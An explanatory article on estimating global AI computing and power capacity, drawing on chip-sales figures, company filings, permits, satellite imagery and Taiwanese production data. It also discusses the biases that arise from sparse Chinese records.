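# Estimating global AI computing and power capacity from United States and Taiwan data, and the biases that follow

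## What a figure for AI capacity counts

AI computing capacity is the quantity of specialised hardware, in the world or in one country, for training and running artificial intelligence models. AI power capacity is the electricity supply needed to run that hardware. Nobody publishes a census of either. Researchers start with Taiwan and the United States, where records are good. They use data on the Taiwanese factories that make most of the leading AI chips, the accounts of the American companies that design and buy those chips, and satellite images and public permits for data-centre sites in the United States. They then extend their estimates to countries that disclose less. Published totals can differ by nearly a factor of two, and much of the difference comes from what each compiler chose to count.

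### Chips and data centres

An AI chip is a processor that does very many simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in training or running a model. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100. The research institute Epoch AI, whose datasets underlie many current estimates, counts chips from five designers: Nvidia, Google (its TPUs), Amazon (Trainium and Inferentia), AMD (the Instinct series) and Huawei (the Ascend series). It leaves out smaller makers such as Groq, Cerebras and Intel because it judges that they would barely change the total.

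A data centre is a building that houses servers, the computers that hold the chips, along with storage, networking equipment, cooling, batteries and backup generators. According to *Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), servers use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre, storage about 5% and networking up to 5%. Cooling varies most, from about 7% at an efficient site run by a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google) to over 30% at a less efficient site that a business runs for itself. An AI data centre is one whose servers mainly carry AI chips. Many sites hold both AI servers and other servers, so the boundary is partly a matter of convention.

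### Counting chips and computing power

The simplest measure is a chip count, but even this can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 joins two B200 GPUs in one unit, and its NVL72 server contains 36 of these units, or 72 GPUs. An order for 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources usually mean the smaller number.

A chip count also treats old and new chips alike. To compare them, analysts use the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic. Most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers, as far as Epoch AI can tell. The conversion is:

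H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

The divisor is the H100's rate without "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros and which most users cannot use. Nvidia's data sheet gives the rate with sparsity, which is twice as high. Comparing one chip's rate with sparsity to another's without it gives a result that is wrong by a factor of two.

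Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, had about 497,000 GPUs in operation at the end of 2025, or 781,000 H100e. The H100e figure is higher because each of the newer Blackwell chips in the fleet does the arithmetic of roughly two and a half H100s. H100e is a theoretical maximum that leaves out memory and the links between chips, and it may misstate the capacity of hardware that uses 4-bit arithmetic to run models for users.

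### One H100, from chip to site

Power figures depend on how much equipment they cover. The narrowest figure is the chip power rating, the maximum power one chip is designed to draw. Data sheets list it as thermal design power (TDP), which is 700 watts (W) for the H100.

An H100's server also contains ordinary processors, memory and network cards, and the server's total power comes to 1,275 W per H100. Storage, management machines and the switches between servers add about 14%, bringing the total to 1,454 W per H100. This figure is IT power, which covers servers, storage and networking but not cooling or electrical losses.

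CoreWeave's disclosures give a second estimate of the same quantity. The company had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW at the end of 2024. It repeated the 2024 figures in testimony to the US Senate. It therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW in 2024, or 1,472 W per added GPU. Epoch AI takes virtually all the added chips to be H100s or H200s, which share the 700 W rating, so the result is close to a direct measurement for this generation. It is within about 1% of the figure built up from the parts.

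The calculation assumes that CoreWeave's megawatts are IT power. Epoch AI defends this assumption on the grounds that companies that sell computing usually report power this way, and the arithmetic also supports it. If the 290 MW included cooling and losses at even 20%, only 1,227 W of IT power would remain for each chip, less than the server alone is rated to draw per chip.

Facility power is IT power plus cooling, power conversion and other site loads. The right ratio for estimating capacity is the peak overhead, or peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is facility power divided by IT power when the site runs at full load. Epoch AI uses 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence about a site. Operators usually publish an annual ratio instead, which compares energy over a whole year and is the right one for estimating energy use. It tends to be lower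 than the peak ratio because cooling needs are highest on a few hot days. Google's annual average in 2025 was 1.09.

| Measure | One H100 | Multiple of the chip's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chip power rating | 700 W | 1.0 |
| With its share of the server | 1,275 W | 1.8 |
| IT power, from CoreWeave's disclosures | 1,472 W | 2.1 |
| Facility power at a peak overhead of 1.2 | 1,766 W | 2.5 |
| Facility power at a peak overhead of 1.4 | 2,061 W | 2.9 |

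The multiples vary with the hardware. For Nvidia's later GB200 servers, Epoch AI multiplies factors of 1.53 for the server, 1.14 for other IT equipment and 1.4 for the site to get 2.44, compared with 2.9 for the H100. The choice of measure matters as much at world scale. The chips in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would draw over 10 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) by themselves, while Epoch AI puts the facility power for all AI chips sold as of 2025 at about 30 GW.

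Converting megawatts into computing power also requires knowing which chips are on site. One megawatt of IT power supports about 680 H100s at 1,472 W each. Helios, a CoreWeave site in Texas, has an estimated 132 MW of IT power and 160,000 H100e, or about 1,200 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* (2026) identifies its chips as B200s. An analyst who applied the Helios ratio to a country full of older chips would greatly overestimate its computing power.

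Energy used over a year is another quantity. It is measured in watt-hours and equals average power, in watts, multiplied by time, in hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so one H100 at full load all year, with the site's overhead at its peak of 1.4 throughout, would account for about 18 megawatt-hours. Actual use is lower because chips idle and cooling takes less power in winter. National statistics usually give energy in terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours). Dividing annual TWh by 8.76 gives the average draw in gigawatts, and dividing that by installed capacity gives the load factor.

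### Made, sold, installed, running and planned

A total for AI capacity depends on whether chips are counted when they are made, sold, delivered, installed or put into operation. Some finished chips have no buyer yet or await delivery. Nvidia's inventory at the end of 2025 was worth $21 billion, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales. Nvidia often sells first to companies that assemble servers, so the final owner may not receive the machines until after Nvidia has recorded the sale. Installation then takes weeks or months. Epoch AI assumes a lag of one quarter between sale and operation when it infers which chips a site contains.

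The market is growing so fast that a one-quarter delay in installing chips makes a large difference to the count. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. If sales tripled every year and every chip took a quarter to install, the installed stock would always be about 24% smaller than the stock sold. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave, whose delays were shorter, had an estimated 852,000 H100e in its possession and 781,000 in operation.

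Capacity figures normally describe the most computing that hardware could do or the most power it could draw. But installed chips may not be running, and those that are rarely draw their full rated power.

Planned capacity is less definite than any of these. In December 2024 CoreWeave had 360 MW of active power and contracts for 1.3 GW. By 2026 it had more than 1.7 GW active and more than 4.6 GW under contract, according to CoreWeave's *AI data centers*. A dataset could list the Helios site at 132 MW of IT power in July 2026, at the 528 MW projected for early 2029, or at more than 3 GW if it counts additional capacity that is only under study. Epoch AI includes planned sites only when construction has started and completion looks likely. A dataset compiled from press announcements would include far more.

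### Location, ownership and use

Researchers can assign capacity to a country by where the chip is, who owns it, or who runs work on it. A chip in Iowa that Google owns and uses to run its own models counts as American by all three measures. But a cluster in Malaysia that an American cloud company owns and rents to a Chinese firm counts as Malaysian by location, American by ownership, and Chinese by use.

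The parts of this case are all real. The IEA names southern Malaysia, with Singapore, as a regional data-centre hub. Epoch AI lists the Chinese company ByteDance among the customers of Oracle's AI cloud, and notes that US export controls, as of early 2026, allowed Chinese firms to rent American chips abroad. Counting by location, ownership or use is correct for different purposes. Malaysia's grid operator needs to know where the cluster is. Someone who wants to know what Chinese developers can train needs to know who uses it, and a count by location or ownership will miss this cluster.

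Use is the hardest of the three to observe. Epoch AI's ownership data do not cover rented computing, and its site records often leave the user uncertain. For example, the entry for Helios gives the location as Texas, the chip owner as CoreWeave and the user as "possibly" OpenAI. Ownership can also be divided. A third company, Galaxy, owned the former cryptocurrency mine that became Helios, and outside investors share ownership of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre near Memphis, which Epoch AI assigns to xAI for simplicity. The ownership figures here refer to who owns the chips.

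### AI capacity and all data-centre capacity

Most official and commercial statistics cover data centres of every kind, including those that host websites, bank records and company email. AI uses a minority of their electricity, but its share is growing fast. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, forecast in June that data centres would consume 565 TWh in 2026 and that AI-optimised servers would account for 31% of it. That share is about 175 TWh, or an average draw of 20 GW. The IEA classifies whole sites instead of servers, and found that consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, against 17% for all data centres. The two measures cover different equipment, because an AI-focused site also runs conventional servers and an ordinary site may house some AI chips.

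The totals for all data centres conflict. The International Data Center Authority (IDCA), a think tank, put world capacity at 67.7 GW in its 2026 report, with 29.2 GW (43%) in the United States, according to Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report*. Durden (2025), in *Mapping Data Center Capacity Around The World*, reposted a graphic that gives the United States 53.7 GW in 2024, or 44% of the world, and credits the IEA for the data. The second US figure is nearly twice the first, although the US shares are almost the same.

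The most likely explanation is that one figure is an average draw and the other an installed maximum. If American data centres drew 29.2 GW in every hour of the year, they would use 256 TWh, or about 6% of US electricity, which matches the share the IDCA reports. Worldwide, a constant draw of 67.7 GW would use 593 TWh a year, or about 2% of all electricity. E&E News, in *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*, reported an IDCA finding of nearly 2%. So the IDCA's "capacity" looks like annual consumption converted to gigawatts. Some doubt remains, because Computer Weekly prints two different electricity shares for Germany (9.5% and 6.1%) and for the United Kingdom (5.8% and 3.6%).

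The IEA's capacity figures, by contrast, refer to total installed nameplate capacity, according to a note on the IEA chart *Data centre capacity as a share of peak demand by selected country*. Nameplate capacity far exceeds actual draw. A chart of IEA data published on Voronoi, a data graphics site, shows 114.3 GW installed worldwide in 2025 and consumption of 485 TWh, which is an average draw of 55 GW and a load factor of 48%. The IEA attributes part of this gap to operators filling their buildings gradually and often requesting larger grid connections than they need at first.

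The difference in units therefore explains most of the gap, but not all of it. The US share of consumption in 2024 was 45% of 415 TWh, or an average of 21 GW, according to the IEA findings that NS Energy summarised. The IDCA's 29.2 GW is well above that, and a year or so of growth explains only part of the difference.

If 53.7 GW is 44% of world capacity, the world had 122 GW in 2024, but the IEA series on Voronoi implies about 97 GW for that year. One series may measure whole facilities and the other only IT equipment, since cooling and losses would account for a difference of about that size, but this is a guess. Visual Capitalist published the graphic and also posted it on Voronoi (2025). The IEA's web pages on AI and energy do not give the 53.7 GW figure. It probably comes from the datafile for the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), which lists installed capacity by region, but it is best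 treated as second-hand.

Other counts fall in between. MSCI's *The data center boom* (2025) reported over 47 GW of capacity under construction, enough to expand the world total by roughly half, which implies that about 94 GW already existed. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reported 43.4 GW operating in the Americas, 93.6% of it in the United States.

| Source | Date of figure | World | United States | What it appears to measure |
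|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDCA, in Computer Weekly | 2026 report | 67.7 GW | 29.2 GW | Average draw |
| IEA consumption, from IEA and NS Energy | World 2025, US 2024 | 55 GW (from 485 TWh) | 21 GW (from 187 TWh) | Average draw |
| IEA series, in Voronoi | 2025, projected | 114.3 GW | not given | Installed capacity |
| Graphic credited to the IEA, in Durden | 2024 | 122 GW (implied) | 53.7 GW | Installed capacity |
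| MSCI | December 2025 | 94 GW (implied) | not given | Existing capacity, basis unstated |
| Data Centre Magazine | June 2026 | not given | 40.6 GW | Operating capacity |

The IDCA and the IEA agree within a few points on the share of the United States, the best-documented country, but this is less reassuring than it looks because they differ by a factor of two on China, the next largest. The IDCA gives China 8.5 GW, or 13% of its world total, while the IEA gives it 25% of world consumption in 2024. Converting units would not remove the difference, since both shares appear to refer to consumption.

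### A known part, an assumed ratio and an inferred whole

Estimates of world capacity take much the same form, whatever they measure. The analyst starts with a well-documented quantity, such as Taiwanese chip output or American site data, and applies a ratio to scale it up to a larger total. To estimate the power of the world's AI chips, for instance, the analyst multiplies the number of chips by their power rating and by an overhead taken from a few known designs.

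When the anchor is a list of sites or clusters, the ratio is the coverage ratio, the share of true capacity that the dataset records:

whole = recorded part ÷ coverage ratio

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database of data centres covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Estimating the world total therefore means multiplying the recorded total by about 2.2, with a range of 1.3 to 3.3. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the coverage of an earlier dataset at 10–20%, which means multiplying by five to ten. In both cases the compilers judged coverage against estimates of chip sales. Multiplying the recorded total by these factors mostly reproduces the chip-sales estimate, so the result cannot serve as an independent check on it.

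The other common method is to subtract the holdings of known owners or countries from a global total and attribute the remainder, called the residual, to the rest of the world. In Epoch AI's ownership data, the residual is roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power, spread across dozens of smaller cloud companies and government-backed projects outside the United States. Any error in the total carries over to the residual, where it is proportionally larger. If known owners hold 75 units of an estimated 100, the residual is 25. If the true total is 110, which is 10% above the estimate, the residual is 35, which is 40% above the estimate.

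Applying the same ratio to different countries causes a different kind of error. Suppose the world has 100 units of capacity, 60 in the United States and 40 elsewhere, and a database records 40 of the American units and 6 of the others, for a coverage of 46%. An analyst who divides both counts by 0.46 estimates 87 units in the United States and 13 elsewhere. The total is correct, but the estimated share outside the United States is 13% instead of 40%.

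## Why the public evidence is mostly American and Taiwanese

American records are fuller than most because companies in the United States have to publish documents for reasons that have little to do with AI. Investors need accounts, and regulators need to know how much diesel exhaust a site will emit. Taiwan also requires disclosures from listed companies, including firms that make the chips and servers.

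### American filings and permits

| Record | Rule or custom behind it | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Annual and quarterly accounts | Securities Exchange Act of 1934 | For the largest companies, under long-standing rules, within 60 days of the end of the year and 40 days of the end of a quarter |
| Earnings calls | Custom, though a federal rule (Regulation FD) bars companies from tipping off selected investors | A few weeks after each quarter |
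| Air-quality permits | Clean Air Act, which state agencies mostly administer | Application before construction |
| Tax-abatement agreements | State law, such as Chapter 312 of the Texas Tax Code | When a city or county approves the deal |
| Texas building registrations | State law on access for disabled people | Around the start of construction |
| Ten-year demand forecasts | Federal Power Act, through a form called FERC 714 | Every June |

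Company accounts give revenue, inventory and capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers). Nvidia's accounts divide its $21 billion inventory into $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of half-finished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components uses this split to estimate how many chips Nvidia had made but not yet sold. The same method fails for Google and Amazon, because outside partners manufacture their chips and their balance sheets don't usefully show the stock. Capital spending is even less precise, because a hyperscaler's total covers land, buildings and ordinary servers as well as AI chips. Its accounts usually separate American assets from foreign ones but don't list most of the foreign countries.

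Air-quality permits give much more detail about single sites. Data centres need them because their backup diesel generators pollute the air, and an application normally lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Plans for one of the sites in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for Anthropic, include 238 diesel emergency generators, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. If an operator wants to keep the whole site running in a blackout, the combined generator capacity roughly equals peak facility power. But some operators back up only part of the load, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database warns that this is increasingly true of the largest AI sites. Applications often also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

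Tax agreements and building registrations fill in other details. In Atlanta, papers submitted to Develop Fulton, the county's development authority, showed that xAI planned to install 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 older A100s in a building it shares with other tenants. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, repeats the count from a Business Insider report. The count could not have come from satellite images, because the tenants share a cooling system. In Texas, developers register building projects with the Department of Licensing and Regulation so that the state can check access for disabled people. The registrations include completion dates, which run as late as May 2028 for a Stargate site in Shackelford County. Epoch AI adds six months for installing and testing equipment.

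Utilities and grid operators publish demand forecasts, and some report large new customers. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported new loads in 2024 that included many large data centres. Such figures are useful for regional totals, but they often omit the customer's name, and a developer may ask several utilities to supply the same project. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that utilities fund, had enough similar data of its own, covering operating, unfinished and announced capacity in each state, to build its latest demand scenarios.

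These records have gaps because local governments differ in what they put online and plans change after approval. For example, the developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight project in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. MediaJustice (2025), a campaign group, objects that officials across the country approve large data centres under non-disclosure agreements and in closed meetings. Such secrecy can hide the customer's name for months, but it rarely removes the need for a permit.

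### Stargate Abilene

A site in Abilene, Texas, one of the best-documented AI sites in the world, shows how far these documents can narrow an estimate. It is part of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. Crusoe developed the eight buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI collected six estimates of each building's facility power, some from companies' statements and others from its own models of cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. For all eight buildings, the range is 1,112 to 1,520 MW, a difference of about 400 MW.

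The public figures can look further apart than they are because some refer to IT power and others to facility power. Crusoe reported 103 MW for each building. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told analysts that six buildings with 618 MW had been delivered, also 103 MW each. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* treats both figures as IT power. At a peak overhead of 1.4, this comes to 144 MW of facility power per building.

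A chip count gives nearly the same answer. Crusoe disclosed that each building would hold 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Nvidia rates the version in its GB200 servers at up to 1,200 W. Multiplying by Epoch AI's factors for the rest of the server and the other IT equipment gives:

50,000 × 1,200 W × 1.53 × 1.14 ≈ 105 MW of IT power

The site's two substations, rated at 200 MW and 1 GW, would allow 150 MW of facility power for each of the eight buildings.

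This agreement is reassuring, but the figures are not fully independent. Oracle and Crusoe are partners at Abilene, and Oracle may have repeated the design capacity that Crusoe had published. The chip count also came from Crusoe. The substations are stronger evidence because anyone can see them from above, but their rating is an upper limit on supply from the grid, and the buildings may draw less.

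Other documents about Abilene could lead a reader to overestimate its computing capacity. Crusoe applied in January 2025 for an air permit to generate power on site, and a year later it had finished 360 MW of generating capacity, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. Only two buildings were running then, with 206 MW of IT power. Lockwood, an engineer who keeps public notes on supercomputers, records a plan to have 64,000 GPUs at Abilene by 2026 and a maximum of 50,000 per building. Multiplying that maximum by eight buildings gives 400,000, over six times the planned number.

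Dates are as hard to establish as sizes. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in satellite images from March 2026. A month later Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational, which covers only Buildings 1 and 2, so Epoch AI moved the start date for Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. Without Oracle's statement, an analyst might have counted another 206 MW two months too early. Oracle gave no date for Buildings 7 and 8, so Epoch AI dated them to 1 November 2026 by assuming that they would take as long to finish as Building 3 had. The start date for a quarter of the 824 MW of IT power now on record for Abilene therefore depends on an inference from photographs.

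### Taiwanese revenue and customs data

Taiwan's evidence concerns production. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to AmCham Taiwan's *How Long Can Taiwan Ride the AI Wave?*. It makes them on wafers, discs of silicon that it cuts into individual processors. International accounting rules require a company to break down its revenue but leave it some choice of categories. TSMC reports its revenue by process generation every quarter, which separates its newest and most expensive wafers from older ones.

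In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC's 3-nanometre generation brought in $8.01 billion, or 28% of its wafer revenue. At $20,000 a wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers. TSMC does not publish the price, and Epoch AI's range of $17,000 to $22,000 gives anywhere from 471,000 wafers down to 364,000. The revenue breakdown also does not separate AI chips from the phone and laptop processors that TSMC makes with the same process for Apple, long its largest customer.

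Taiwanese companies report revenue sooner than American ones. Article 36 of Taiwan's Securities and Exchange Act requires listed companies, including server assemblers such as Quanta, to announce each month's revenue by the tenth of the following month. A sale in July therefore appears in a Taiwanese company's figures by 10 August. American companies don't have to report monthly, so one whose quarter ends in September may not file accounts covering that sale until early November. The monthly figure is a single total, so an analyst has to estimate how much of it comes from AI. Quanta expected AI servers to make up about 80% of its server revenue in 2026, which is a reasonable starting point, but that share can't be applied directly to the monthly total because Quanta also sells laptops.

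Taiwan's Ministry of Finance compiles trade statistics by category and destination from exporters' customs declarations, and usually releases them within about ten days of the end of each month. Taiwan exported $640 billion of goods in 2025, and about 40% of that was semiconductors. The categories do not cleanly separate AI hardware from other goods, and the figures omit servers that Taiwanese firms assemble elsewhere. Quanta is considering more investment in the United States and Thailand, which would move more of its output outside Taiwan's export data.

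The Taiwanese and American accounts also overlap. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts, "All my AI customers are in the U.S." TSMC's revenue and Nvidia's costs therefore cover many of the same chips, which makes them a good check on each other for Nvidia. Neither figure covers the Ascend chips made for Huawei in Chinese factories.

### Evidence from other countries

Most of the firm figures come from the United States and Taiwan, but some of the evidence on memory comes from South Korea. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor, and the leading supplier is SK Hynix, a South Korean company. HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary kind of computer memory, and SK Hynix said that HBM made up roughly 30% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Epoch AI estimates the size of the world market by dividing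 SK Hynix's HBM revenue by an estimate of its market share from Counterpoint Research, a market research firm. For annual totals, Epoch AI relies on Micron, an American rival of SK Hynix, which put the HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

Some of the evidence that analysts call Taiwanese does not come from Taiwanese disclosures. TSMC combines processors and memory into finished AI chips using a packaging process called CoWoS. The number of wafers this process can handle each month is among the most widely used figures for estimating world production. TSMC does not publish it, so Epoch AI relies on trade publications and industry analysts, who put it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025.

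The Dutch company ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto wafers, reports its sales by machine type and buyer's region, including China. These figures help show where chip factories are expanding. But they provide little information about AI chips, because a factory can use the same machine for phone processors, and there is a long delay between installing a machine and selling the chips it helps make.

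Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips listed in Shanghai, must publish an annual report within four months of the end of its financial year. This makes it a useful exception to Chinese secrecy, but an analyst still has to assume a price per chip to estimate sales volume from revenue, and the accounts do not include the chips' locations. Huawei, a much larger supplier, is unlisted, and its annual report does not include a count of its Ascend chips. ByteDance, one of the largest Chinese buyers, is also private.

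European law, unlike American law, obliges operators to report on their data centres every year, but the public sees mainly aggregate figures. For individual European sites, researchers still depend on planning documents, company announcements and images.

Satellites can photograph a site in any country. The large cooling units that AI data centres need are difficult to hide, and images sometimes show that the official record is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined images of a site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies between companies' announcements and activity on the ground. But images of equipment need interpretation. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and its model estimated 1.5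 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, though one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Analysts have fewer documents for Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia than for Abilene, so they have to rely more on indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the campus at 170 MW of IT power in November 2026. Epoch AI judged that buildings were running because satellite images showed cars parked outside and coloured streaks over the cooling fans, a sign that the fans were moving as the satellite passed. For one building, it also had a local government notice of completion. To estimate the number of chips, it multiplied each building's reported capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone. The campus's own share may be quite different. At Abilene, the developer and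 the chip owner had both published figures for the buildings.

Site records are therefore heavily American, even though the images are global. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) opened the database that November with 13 sites, all in the United States. A year later the database covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, and 37 of those sites were in five American states. Epoch AI has been expanding the database abroad, using a lower size threshold for foreign sites to make the coverage more balanced.

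Journalists mostly rely on the same few groups that compile data. According to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, the *New York Times* said in a July 2026 article that the industry's lack of transparency made world capacity difficult to measure, and that it had relied on groups including Epoch AI, Cleanview and SemiAnalysis. When a newspaper's total matches Epoch AI's, it may therefore be the same estimate.

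### Why Chinese sites are missing

Globaia's *The Build-out* (2026) counts three Chinese sites among the 86 then in Epoch AI's database, and attributes the small number to the limits of open sources. Planned Chinese sites are even harder to find. EPRI remarked in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, that Chinese plans are absent from the repositories researchers usually consult.

Part of the problem is how Chinese organisations publish data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* used Chinese-speaking analysts and still found that official announcements often omitted the type and number of chips. Some gave computing performance without saying whether it referred to 8-bit, 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic. Others gave one total for a zone with several campuses, or counted server racks, which can hold very different numbers of chips. The paper found the same faults in other countries, but less often.

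Owners also have reasons to keep quiet. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of Chinese supercomputers often led to American sanctions on the organisations behind them. In 2022, China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a voluntary ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. That October, the United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China, and a company that had bought smuggled chips would have even more to lose from publicity.

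Researchers also withhold some of what they find. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* leaves out its method for finding Chinese systems because Chinese websites cited in earlier reports were then censored or replaced with malware. Epoch AI removed the names of Chinese clusters from the public version of the paper's dataset, which it has since retired, and rounded their specifications to one significant figure. As a result, outsiders cannot match these entries to satellite images or company reports.

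China publishes national counts of data centres. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives 633 large and very large data centres and 60 "intelligent computing centres" for 2023. But a count without names, sizes or chips cannot replace a list of sites, and counts vary with the definition of a data centre. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* compares over 5,300 cloud data centres in the United States with around 400 in China, but says the Chinese number may be nearer 700.

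*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated that its dataset's coverage was 10–20%, and about the same for China as for the United States, which is some evidence that Chinese records are not always thinner. However, the two estimates had different foundations, because the compilers could compare their total with a national figure only for China, using data from the market research firm IDC. They had also found only 8,000 of ByteDance's reported 310,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, or 3%, compared with 43% of Meta's H100s, though they knew some Chinese systems only by their total performance. The dataset drew on news reports and announcements, which exist in both countries. The gap plausibly widened when researchers turned to permits, which are much easier to obtain in the United States.

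### Two countries with the same capacity

Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 MW of IT power in operation, split between two campuses of 300 MW each and eight sites of 50 MW each. Each country has also cleared land for another 600 MW. Only country A publishes permits. Someone compiling data on both countries searches news reports, satellite images and whatever documents are available.

In A, the compiler finds both campuses and six of the smaller sites, and permits give the planned size of the new buildings. In B, the compiler finds one campus through a news report and roughly estimates its capacity at 300 MW from images of its cooling equipment. Nobody has reported the location of the other campus. The smaller sites look like warehouses, and the compiler can't estimate capacity from cleared land alone.

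| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| True operating capacity | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Recorded operating capacity | 900 MW | 300 MW |
| True capacity under development | 600 MW | 600 MW |
| Recorded capacity under development | 600 MW | 0 MW |

In the database, A has three times the capacity of B, and A's capacity grows by two-thirds while B's stays the same. The estimate for B's one known campus is also less certain, because the compiler has no document to check it against.

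Country C has a single 300 MW campus, no others planned and no published permits, and its database entry is identical to B's. Measuring each country's known campus more carefully would not tell the two apart. To do that, the compiler needs evidence that does not depend on finding sites, such as the number of chips each country has made or imported, or the electricity its data centres use. It would also help to record where the compiler searched and how small a site the search could have detected, so that readers do not mistake a blank entry for a zero.

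China resembles both B and C, because Chinese sites are certainly missing from the records and China very probably also has much less AI computing power than the United States. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI figures reported by the *New York Times*. This is around 6% of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimated had been sold worldwide by then. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms use abroad, so it probably understates what they can use. The research house Bernstein put China's AI computing power in 2025 at about 14% of the American level, an estimate that would have to be too low by a factor of seven for the two countries to be equal.

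## Estimating the world's AI chips from Taiwanese production and American company accounts

TSMC makes and packages nearly all the leading AI chips designed outside China, and Nvidia's chips supply about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. An analyst can therefore use TSMC's packaging capacity to estimate how many chips are made, or estimate how many are sold by dividing Nvidia's revenue by its chip prices and adding estimates for other designers. For Nvidia's chips of 2023 and 2024, the two methods give totals within 2% of each other, but the estimates contain larger errors that partly cancel out.

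### From packaging wafers to gigawatts

In CoWoS packaging, TSMC places processors and stacks of memory on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries signals between them. It prints the interposers on round wafers and cuts them apart, so the size of an interposer determines how many chips a packaging wafer can yield. The calculation has two steps:

working chips = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

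server power = working chips × chip power rating × allowance for the rest of the server

The packaging yield is the share of packages that work.

De Vries-Gao's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a commentary in the journal *Joule*, was an early use of this method. Operators do not publish the electricity use of their AI hardware, but analysts broadly agreed on TSMC's packaging capacity. Analysts put it at 126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024, and TSMC confirmed that its capacity had more than doubled. Nvidia's estimated share was 44% in 2023 and 48% in 2024.

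Most of Nvidia's 2024 wafers went into its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. De Vries-Gao subtracted 43,000 wafers for the newer Blackwell chips, which left 115,059. One wafer holds enough interposers for 29 Hopper chips, and the yield was over 99%, so de Vries-Gao rounded it to 100%:

115,059 × 29 × 100% ≈ 3.34 million Hopper chips

Repeating the same steps for Nvidia's other chips and for AMD's, and multiplying by each chip's power rating, gives 3.8 GW for everything the two companies produced in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia and AMD used only 57% of TSMC's packaging capacity, so De Vries-Gao divided by 0.57 to include Google and the other customers, which gives 6.7 GW. The rest of the server adds at least 79%, for a total of 12.0 GW.

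De Vries-Gao converted this into actual power demand by assuming that the hardware runs at 65% of its rated power and that cooling and losses add 20%. This gives 5.3 GW for Nvidia and AMD alone and 9.4 GW for all of TSMC's packaging customers. Over a year that would be 46 to 82 TWh, or 11–20% of the electricity all data centres used in 2024. TSMC planned to double its packaging capacity again in 2025. If the power demand of each year's output doubled too, the total would reach 23 GW by the end of 2025.

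This projection is higher than Epoch AI's later estimate of about 30 GW for chips sold through 2025 when both are measured the same way. The 23 GW is an average draw, while Epoch AI's figure is facility power at full load. Dividing 23 GW by 0.65 converts de Vries-Gao's projection to Epoch AI's basis, giving about 35 GW.

| Estimate | Chips covered | Chip ratings alone | Facility power at full load | Average draw |
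|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries-Gao | Made in 2023 and 2024 | 6.7 GW | 14.4 GW | 9.4 GW |
| de Vries-Gao, projection | Made from 2023 to 2025 | 16.4 GW | 35 GW | 23 GW |
| Epoch AI | Sold from 2022 to 2025 | 12 GW | 30 GW | not given |

Some figures in the table are conversions that use each source's own factors. The two sources differ most on the chips, where de Vries-Gao's projection is over a third higher than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's larger allowance for servers and buildings closes much of the gap.

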